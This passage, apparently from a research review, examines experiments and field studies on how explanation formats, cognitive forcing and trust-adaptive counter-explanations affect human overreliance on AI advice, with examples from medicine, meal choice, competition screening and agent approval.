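| Answer first | No AI until they had made a choice, then the suggestion and explanation, with a chance to revise |
| Wait | A message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation |
| Ask for advice | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |

Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each of three batches earned another $3. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs or between the two ordinary explanation designs, so the next table combines the designs within each group.

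| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices correct, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The estimates in the second row follow from the first and third rows. For example, the estimate for ordinary explanations is (12 × 56% − 3 × 8%) ÷ 9 = 72%.

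Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and seems to have increased underreliance by about five. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore grew from roughly 8 points to 19, which suggests that they became better at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller loss when it was right offset the larger gain when it was wrong. At these rates, forcing would lower accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time.

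Forcing also recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people who used the forcing designs. Forcing had no clear effect on overreliance when Buçinca and colleagues counted only cases where people copied both of the AI's choices (26%, compared with 30% for ordinary explanations).

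The errors were unusually easy to check because the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that one was missing. A loan officer who pauses for 30 seconds over an applicant's file may have nothing similar to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Extra thought may not have helped because nobody can confirm future violence, like loan repayment, at the time of the decision.

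Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited, because those 49 had mostly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. This was reasonable, but it removed the least attentive participants, whose behaviour matters most if forcing is meant to make inattentive people think.

### Ratings and need for cognition

The experiment's average ratings only partly support the claim it is often cited for, that people dislike the designs that help them most.

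| Rating from 1 to 5 | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the complexity ratings differed significantly between ordinary explanations and forcing. The other evidence for a trade-off is correlational. People who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong, but naturally sceptical people would give lower ratings and reject more bad advice with any design. If forcing did make participants think more, they didn't report finding the task harder.

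Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score on a four-question measure of need for cognition. The first row of the table is an estimate, calculated as before.

| | High need for cognition: ordinary | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI ingredient accepted (estimate) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| Wrong AI ingredient accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
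| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |

With cognitive forcing, people who enjoy thinking accepted wrong advice 20 percentage points less often and right advice about four points less often. The others accepted wrong advice 13 points less often, which was not a significant change, and right advice about seven points less often. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice therefore grew by about 16 points in the first group and six in the second, so a larger share of the second group's change looks like general suspicion of the advice.

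The paper concludes that cognitive forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition and could widen existing inequalities. That may be true, but the paper analysed people with high and low need for cognition separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and by similar amounts. People with a high need for cognition also had more room to reduce their overreliance, since they accepted 77% of the wrong suggestions with ordinary explanations.

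People with a high need for cognition gained more from forcing but liked it less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while neither rating changed significantly among people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who do not enjoy thinking might therefore tolerate and benefit from stricter rules. They also propose using forcing only for the small share of decisions where it is likely to help, which would require a system that can predict which decisions those are.

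A later study found that temperament played a similar role. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Beijing Normal University studied how 1,000 students dealt with ChatGPT's answers. The students' general willingness to think influenced their responses more than their desire to find out whether a particular claim was accurate.

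### Explanations that leave part of the reasoning to the user

The forcing designs in the meal experiment changed the timing of the explanation. Another approach is to show the explanation immediately but leave some of it out. A loan officer might read that an applicant owes 30% of her income and missed a payment, but have to decide for himself whether that justifies a refusal.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested such partial explanations in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has an assigned length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

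| Explanation | Overreliance on wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | Highest |
| Partial | Significantly lower than with none |
| Full | Lowest |

In these two tasks, people were more careful with complete explanations than with unfinished ones, as the verifiability account would predict. The rules-of-thumb account predicts the opposite. Leaving out part of an explanation gives people a reason to think, but it also removes something they could have checked, and here that loss seems to have mattered more.

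The ranking reflects only how people handled wrong suggestions, not how many right ones they rejected. Partial explanations could easily lead to more of those rejections, since someone who can't complete the reasoning may reject a correct suggestion. The ranking also doesn't show whether partial explanations made people work harder, since a person who ignores the missing step does no more work than someone given a recommendation without an explanation.

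Task difficulty affected whether people engaged with the cognitive forcing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), by the study's lead researcher, reports that participants did so when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. In this study too, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. In a doctoral thesis on high-stakes decisions, Zhang likewise found that people were especially prone to overreliance when decisions were hard. Partial explanations may therefore fail in the cases where people most need help.

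### Explanations phrased as questions

An explanation phrased as a question also leaves the user to judge whether the stated fact supports the conclusion. Instead of reading that high debts led to a refusal, the loan officer might read, "If an applicant already owes 30% of her income, does it follow that she can't afford another £12,000?"

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared questions of this kind with causal explanations and with no feedback. Their 204 participants judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Those who read questions recognised flawed statements better than either of the other groups.

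The result shows that questions can improve reasoning about an argument, but it provides little evidence about overreliance, because the AI in the experiment was always right and participants never had to recognise bad advice. A question based on a mistaken AI judgement might lead people to doubt a sound argument, or it might be less harmful than a mistaken explanation because it doesn't state the conclusion. Testing this would require an experiment in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

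In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make 20 decisions each about meals for someone with diabetes, with an AI that was right 77.5% of the time. Participants answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. The suggestion alone produced considerable overreliance. When it was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers (46%).

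Questions from the AI increased participants' engagement, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and they had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.302). Showing confidence levels did improve accuracy (p = 0.004), and Chen and colleagues estimated that this required less than a third as much processing as the questions. They suggest that the questions overloaded people.

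With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Participants also read the questions only after they had answered twice, and someone who has just switched to the AI's answer may be reluctant to switch back. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, the questions replaced the explanation, so the two experiments tested different uses of the format.

### Evidence for and against without a recommendation

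Miller argues that cognitive forcing does not go far enough, because it delays the recommendation but still explains only the option the machine chose. For example, a loan officer who had to decide first and favoured approval would then read why the system recommends refusal, but would get no help testing his own view. In Miller's alternative, the officer picks an option to consider and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

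The version that Le, Miller and colleagues built in 2024 gives each piece of evidence a weight. In the loan example, the weight towards default would be:

*weight = log (share of defaulters with this feature ÷ share of repayers with this feature)*

Suppose 30% of past defaulters had missed a card payment the year before, compared with 10% of people who repaid. The missed payment has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, towards default. If 60% of defaulters and 80% of repayers had held their jobs for over a year, the applicant's 14 months in her job have a weight of log 0.75, or about −0.29, which counts in her favour. If the two facts are independent within each group, the officer can add the weights. Together, the two facts multiply the odds of default by 2.25.

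Le and colleagues tested the approach on house prices. People using it made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation, and relied less on the AI, although underreliance rose slightly. The gain in accuracy suggests that they weren't just more suspicious of the AI. But although the system gives no recommendation, the weights it shows still come from the model. If the officer simply adds them up and follows the total, he is accepting a recommendation that he has calculated himself, including any error in the weights.

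*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues compared three designs for helping people classify texts. One design gave a recommendation, another listed the features for and against each possible answer, and a third listed only the features against the answer the participant preferred. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations were not always the most effective. Reicherts and colleagues note that results from such a simple task may have little bearing on complicated decisions.

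A study with pilots was closer to ordinary work. The AI showed useful information throughout the decision, such as constraints at nearby airports, but did not name the best airport. Reicherts and colleagues report that pilots accepted this support more readily than recommendations and overrelied on it less. Combining the two made decisions faster. The pilots' main difficulty was bringing together information from several sources, so the support reduced their work, whereas most other formats in this group add to it.

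Explanations that present both sides have not always helped so far. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, two-sided reasons did not help overall. Le and colleagues' approach may have done better because it showed participants how strongly each feature counted, which two fluent paragraphs on opposite sides do not show.

### Reasons the AI may be wrong, shown when trust is high

A counter-explanation argues against the AI's own recommendation. Always showing one casts doubt on both right and wrong advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested whether counter-explanations work better when people see them only when their trust is high.

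They used two tasks. University graduates answered school science questions with two options each, and doctors chose diagnoses for invented patients. Working alone, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Each person went through 30 problems in the same way:

1. The participant answered alone.
2. The simulated AI gave its answer and a confidence figure, and the participant could revise.
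3. The participant learned the right answer.
4. The participant rated how far they trusted the AI to help, from 0 to 10.

The AI was right 71% of the time, but only 64% in one version of the science task, where it also overstated its confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason used the narrow definition of reliance, measuring it only in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

In a first study, with no added explanations, trust predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

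For the main experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote one or two reasons why each answer might be wrong, without rejecting it altogether. One group never saw these counter-explanations, another always did, and a third saw them only after rating their trust at 9 or 10. Each group had 30 people for the science tasks and 20 for the diagnoses.

At moments of high trust, the third group's overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than that of the group without counter-explanations, depending on the task, and its accuracy was 8% to 20% higher. Srinivasan and Thomason also add the rates of overreliance and underreliance. This total is lower when the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong advice is wider. It fell by 19% to 36%, which shows that people became better at telling right advice from wrong and did not just accept less of it.

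Showing counter-explanations every time worked less well. With the overconfident AI, people at moments of high trust did worse than if they had seen none. Srinivasan and Thomason think people examine these explanations less closely when they see them constantly.

Similarly, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when people saw them only after rating their trust at 4 or lower. Doctors' accuracy fell when they saw these explanations for every case. Showing each kind of explanation at the right moment gave the best results overall. This fits the persuasion account, in which persuasive reasons help people who would otherwise dismiss good advice but harm those who already trust the AI too much.

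Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another experiment on the science questions, people with high trust had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. This pause reduced inappropriate reliance even though it came with no explanation. Showing people with low trust a 10-second message that the AI was thinking, before its answer appeared, did not help. Participants who saw supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may also have contributed to those results.

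Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 people. The model wrote ten separate lines of reasoning for each science question, and the most common conclusion became its answer. If any line reached the other conclusion, one such line served as the counter-explanation.

| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
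| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Gap, low and high trust combined | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
| Accuracy, low and high trust combined | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are some of the largest improvements in discrimination from any format, but the comparison has a weakness. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, but then compared only the moments when trust was high or low. An explanation can change how much people trust the AI on the next question, so the people who reach a rating of 9 or 10 may differ between groups. When the researchers included every disagreement between participant and AI, counter-explanations still helped in almost all comparisons, but less.

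The method also depends on information that most systems lack. Participants learned the right answer after every problem and then rated their trust, whereas a loan officer may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and from people's answers. Their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the actual ratings, and none of their approaches reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

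High trust is also sometimes correct. If the AI is much better than the user, showing a counter-explanation at a trust rating of 9 would mostly give the user reasons to reject good advice. The researchers suggest comparing the user's trust with the AI's reliability, which would avoid this problem, but the system would need a measure of both. They also accept that showing reasons selectively may be unsuitable where users need full transparency.

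### Comments on the user's own reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues tested AI support that builds on what the user has written. Their 21 participants used two versions of an AI assistant to adjust an investment portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old, choosing among 31 funds. RecommendAI suggested funds. ExtendAI asked participants to explain what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its own comments added in bold.

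With this format, the loan officer would write "She has a steady income, so I would approve" and get the sentence back with a note about the £9,000 the applicant owes. He would not have to compare his reasoning with a separate argument. Like the contrastive explanations that Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2024, the comments address what the user thinks, but the system uses the reasons he wrote down instead of inferring them.

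| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment outcomes | Slightly worse | Slightly better |
| New ideas | More | Fewer |
| Cognitive effort | Less | More |
| Fit with participants' own thinking | Worse | Better |

Participants' overall preferences were evenly split and varied with personality, expertise and way of making decisions. With so few participants, the better outcomes are weak evidence. Investment also has no single right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether participants rejected bad comments more often than good ones. An officer may quickly spot a mistaken comment inside his own paragraph because he knows what he meant, or may accept it because it seems to continue his thought.

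## Evidence from clinicians and workplaces

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, who often knew little about the task and had little at stake. Doctors and professional reviewers can check a recommendation against years of knowledge, so explanations might help them more. Explanations improved radiologists' accuracy in one experiment, but in larger experiments they did not reliably stop professionals from following wrong advice.

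### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a model with a systematic bias. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

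The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI, and 73.0% of these diagnoses were right. They then diagnosed six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to also see image explanations, which showed the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

| Accuracy (change from 73.0% without AI) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
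|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, about a fifth of what they had lost to the biased model. This improvement was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval allows. But clinicians with explanations clearly still did much worse than they had without AI.

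The researchers had expected the errors to be obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the biased model focusing on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. But recognizing a misplaced highlight as a warning takes more knowledge than seeing that a line crosses the wall of a maze. A person has to know what highlights mean and that a model can go wrong in this way. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Some may have thought that the model's judgement was sound and the highlight just illustrated it poorly.

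The loan officer would need similar knowledge if a feature explanation put the applicant's postcode at the top. He could read the chart correctly and still not realise that a postcode should play no part in the decision.

The participants treated patients in hospital and did not specialize in reading X-rays, so radiologists might have noticed more. The study measured accuracy, not how often people accepted a wrong prediction. Most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

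### Radiologists and neurosurgeons

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, published in December 2024, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy averaged 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% with the AI's output alone, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. Since balanced accuracy gives diseased and healthy images equal weight, the share of healthy images that radiologists cleared must have risen from about 68% to 77%.

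The verifiability account could explain this. A radiologist who knows where the AI suspects a lesion can look there and see whether there is one. The clinicians in the respiratory study had to work out why a patient could not breathe properly, which they could not determine from any single area of an X-ray. However, the figures for radiologists combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so some of the false alarms that disappeared may have been the radiologists' own rather than the AI's.

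Highlighting the image regions that influenced an AI's prediction does not necessarily make clinicians more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three stages in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

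Some clinical studies cannot show overreliance because the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the advice was right.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of medical images and found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. Explanations with many inaccuracies lowered performance when the answer was right. People did better with an explanation when its quality matched that of the answer. Making explanations more factual could therefore increase overreliance unless they also get visibly worse when the AI is wrong.

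### Boxes compared with example images

An online experiment compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays to 220 American doctors, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. It ran from April to September 2022. A local explanation drew boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis, for the doctor to inspect. A global explanation showed a typical image of the suggested condition from the AI's training data, and the doctor had to judge whether the two images were alike.

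Each doctor saw eight cases. The simulated AI was right on six and wrong on two, and gave its confidence as between 65% and 94%. Doctors could accept its diagnosis, edit it or discard it.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
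| Time spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses than example images when the AI was right. The difference when the AI was wrong was small and could easily be due to chance. At these rates, boxes would give higher overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 25% of the time, so they were the better format for any AI accurate enough to be useful.

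Neither format protected doctors from the AI's errors. They reached the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, and on average spent less than a second longer on those cases. Si and colleagues saw the same lack of extra attention among people checking facts with a language model.

Doctors caught the AI's errors much more often in some cases than in others. When the AI mistook pneumonia in the upper right lung for congested blood vessels, 24 of 45 doctors gave the right diagnosis. When it mistook a broken rib for a nodule, only 8 of 58 did. But the fracture was hard to see. Only just over half of the doctors diagnosed it even when the AI had correctly pointed it out, so many would probably have missed it without any advice. Because the doctors didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, the experiment cannot measure overreliance in the narrow sense.

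The researchers also calculated a score for "simple trust", which rises when a doctor quickly agrees with the AI's advice. The score was higher with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the researchers interpret this as "reliance without verification". But doctors could have checked the advice just as carefully and finished sooner, because looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two whole images.

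When the AI was right, boxes helped the non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped the radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-specialists, while example images shown with low confidence make specialists sceptical. But in high-confidence cases the researchers had also drawn the boxes more precisely and chosen more typical example images, so doctors could have been responding to the quality of the explanation.

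Explanation format had no significant effect on how useful the doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a survey of these doctors would not have revealed the seven-point difference in accuracy. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it cannot show whether either format was better than no explanation.

### Four formats in a conversational system

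*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes an experiment in which 22 clinicians found decision trees the least demanding format and flowcharts the most demanding. The format also affected how long they took and how much they trusted the AI.

The participants, general practitioners aged 27 to 39, each diagnosed 40 patients whose lung disease could have been a cancer or an infection such as tuberculosis. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read each patient's file, then saw the AI's diagnosis and an explanation, and chose one of three possible answers. Every doctor used all four explanation formats with both a more accurate AI and a less accurate one.

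| Format | Time, more reliable AI | Time, less reliable AI | Difference | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 79.0 seconds | 107.0 seconds | 28.0 seconds | 4.05 |
| Table | 85.2 seconds | 91.1 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 87.3 seconds | 96.1 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 98.8 seconds | 112.6 seconds | 13.8 seconds | 3.53 |

Doctors using decision trees were the fastest when the AI was reliable, but slowed down by far the most when it was not. A good format should have this effect, because it lets people put less effort into sound recommendations and more into doubtful ones. The researchers suggest that doctors used the extra time to check the AI's advice. The doctors could also have been confused, since a tree that leads to a wrong diagnosis may be hard to follow.

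The doctors were nearly always right, so their accuracy can't show whether one format was better at exposing mistakes. Average accuracy ranged from 95.5% with flowcharts to 97.3% with decision trees, a difference of about four errors in the 220 diagnoses made with each format. Having only three answers to choose from may have made the task too easy to reveal a difference between formats.

The high accuracy still limits how much the doctors could have overrelied on the AI. With the less reliable AI, they answered 95.5% of cases correctly, or about 0.9 errors per doctor in 20 cases. If the AI was wrong at least once in every set of five, each doctor saw at least four wrong diagnoses, and doctors accepted at most about 23% of them. That is far below the rates in most of the laboratory experiments. These doctors read the whole file before seeing the advice, so many had probably already formed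 their own view.

Highlighted text was the most popular format, chosen by eight of the 22 doctors, who said it was familiar and kept the case details in view. Five preferred decision trees, three tables and two flowcharts, while four had no preference. A hospital that chose by popularity would pick a format that did not lead to the lowest load, the shortest times or the highest accuracy.

### Written reasons in a real competition

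*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that tested written reasons on decisions an organisation had to make. MIT Solve runs annual challenges for projects with a social purpose and needed to screen entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries to decide which met the minimum standard for the next round. The 72 "experts" were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, and the other 156 people came from the wider community.

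The language model GPT-4 recommended whether to pass or fail each entry. The researchers compared screeners who worked without AI, screeners who saw only the recommendation and screeners who also saw written reasons for it. They randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions and gave them a random selection of entries.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the screeners made 3,002 decisions. The next table shows the share that matched GPT-4's recommendation. Its figures come from Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which summarizes a later version of the research.

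| Condition | Decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 54% |
| Bare recommendation | About 75% |
| Recommendation with written reasons | About 75% |

Screeners without AI never saw the recommendations, so their 54% agreement rate is the baseline. Seeing a recommendation raised agreement by about 21 percentage points.

The researchers found that written reasons increased compliance, mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry. In the earliest version of the paper, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 with written reasons when its judgement concerned subjective criteria. The reasons made no difference when it recommended passing an entry or failed one on an objective criterion. The last two rows show equal rates, but rounding to "about 75%" could hide a small overall increase.

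Extra compliance did not lead to better decisions. The researchers judged quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version, bare recommendations improved quality but recommendations with written reasons did not. The reasons made screeners less likely to advance entries the experts would have rejected, but substantially more likely to reject entries the experts would have advanced.

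This is worrying because following more of GPT-4's recommendations should improve decisions if most of them are right. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 entries and is right about 70 of them. If written reasons led screeners to follow ten more of these recommendations at random, about seven of the extra rejections would be right and decisions would improve. For quality to stay the same or fall, at least half of the extra rejections must be mistakes. Either the reasons were more persuasive where GPT-4 was wrong, or its recommendations to reject were right no more than half the time.

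The researchers favour the first kind of explanation. They argue that written reasons suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, because people rely on the text instead of checking independently. The persuasion account predicts this. In the 2025 version, the reasons also had more influence when they were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

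Mouse-click records showed that screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria were more likely to override it, especially if the recommendation came with written reasons. The reasons may have given attentive screeners something to dispute, while most others accepted them. But screeners who already disagreed with a recommendation also had more cause to click, so the clicking may not have led to the overrides.

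In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both bare AI recommendations and recommendations with written reasons led to better decisions than working alone. In the latest version of the paper, only bare recommendations led to better decisions. Across all the evidence on decision quality, written reasons were no better than a bare recommendation, but whether they are better than having no AI seems to depend on the analysis.

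The small number of entries is another limit. Although each received about 63 decisions on average, GPT-4 judged only 48 entries and was wrong about only some of them. A few unusual entries with convincing but mistaken reasons could have influenced the result considerably. The study also had only 228 participants, although the researchers had planned for around 400, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

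The four experts' opinions are also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. When a screener disagreed with the experts about an unconventional idea, the screener may have been right. The loan officer's errors are easier to define because the bank learns whether each borrower repaid, though it never learns whether the applicants he refused would have.

### What professionals say about explanations

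In 2025, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues published a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Workers also said they spent less time producing material and more time checking and adapting what the AI had produced.

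These answers can't show whether the workers overrelied on AI, because people can't report accepting errors they never noticed, and they usually reject the ones they do notice. Less effort isn't proof of overreliance either. Under the cost-benefit account, it makes sense to check less when a system is good at the task. The survey also measured people only once, so it can't show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking or whether people who dislike checking prefer to believe that they don't need to.

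In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The interviews took place between February and July 2024. Six of the 14 clinicians said that the need for an explanation depends on how complicated the patient or the decision is. One nurse contrasted a simple decision, such as which bed to give a patient, with a complicated one, such as diagnosing a pneumonia that might be another lung disease.

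Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are important for establishing trust in a new tool but become less important as clinicians gain experience with it. The cost-benefit account predicts this change. As a result, however, clinicians could stop reading explanations just before the rare case in which one would have revealed a mistake.

The interviewers then showed the clinicians two alerts, each with two explanations that disagreed. For one patient, the first explanation put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the second left it out. Such differences did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. But both alerts were accurate, so ignoring a poor explanation was the right response, and the exercise couldn't show how they would respond to a false alert with a plausible explanation. None of them had worked with an AI-driven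 tool of this kind, so they were also partly predicting their own behaviour.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, combined questions with a test in which 23 health professionals reviewed ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. An AI tool called CORONET recommended whether to admit each patient to hospital or send them home. For the first five patients, the professionals saw a score. For the other five, they also saw a chart comparing the patient with earlier ones and a list of the features that had influenced the score.

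Before the test, 87% of participants wanted to know which features had contributed to a recommendation, and 96% wanted to know how uncertain it was. But seeing the explanations did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or their sense of understanding the model. The result closest to significance was a small increase in how helpful they thought the tool would be when they were unsure (p = 0.056).

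CORONET was wrong about one patient in each set of five because it assesses the severity of COVID-19 but does not account for emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. A list of influential features cannot include a factor the model does not use, so professionals had to notice the omission themselves. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but increased overreliance among some participants, who used them to confirm what they already believed. Neither effect is firmly established, because each condition had only one wrong recommendation, about a different patient, and the order was always the same.

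*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (July 2026) reports interviews with radiologists about software that judges how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists said that different explanations exposed different mistakes. One format let them check individual lesions but did little to show how the AI had combined those lesions into a stage. Another, which they trusted most, followed clinical reasoning more closely but increased their cognitive load. Their comments suggest that no single format would be enough for a decision with several steps.

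Such studies often treat trust as the goal. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review from October 2024, found that explanations were linked to higher perceived trust in four of seven medical-imaging studies. In one of them, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Greater trust is useful only if the pathologists trusted the system too little before, which a question about trust cannot establish.

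### Approving what an agent does

Software in daily use can log whether a person opened an explanation, changed a recommendation or approved an action, which avoids the problem of self-report. But an approval rate has the same weakness as the agreement fraction. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, asks permission for 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do damage. A user who approves 980 could have blocked all 20 harmful actions, or approved them all and blocked 20 harmless ones. Her approval rate is 98% either way, but her overreliance rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

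A company can use its logs to show overreliance only if someone later judges which actions were right. To show that one format caused less overreliance than another, the company would also have to assign formats at random. Otherwise, a difference might arise because more careful users open detailed explanations, or because users open them only when something already looks wrong.

Agents also change what an explanation is for. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways people oversee agents. They set the task, limits and permissions before the agent starts, watch for serious failures while it works, and reconstruct what happened after it finishes. Data & Society considers all three necessary but limited.

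In every format in the loan example, the officer sees one recommendation and then decides. An agent, however, can take many steps across several systems before anyone looks, and by then a small mistake may have altered data or deleted files. An explanation given afterwards can help a scientist find the damage, but it comes too late for her to reject the step that caused it. If the agent explained every step before taking it, she could reject that step, but she would get so many requests that she might stop reading them.

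### How professionals differ from laboratory participants

Professional knowledge helps in some situations. In the study that tracked doctors' eyes, intensive-care specialists paid more attention to dangerous doses. In Lee and Chew's study, therapists' accuracy fell less than students' when the AI was wrong. In the experiment with boxes and example images, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points lower than correct advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.39 points lower for doctors in other fields. Specialists seem to have been better at recognizing bad advice.

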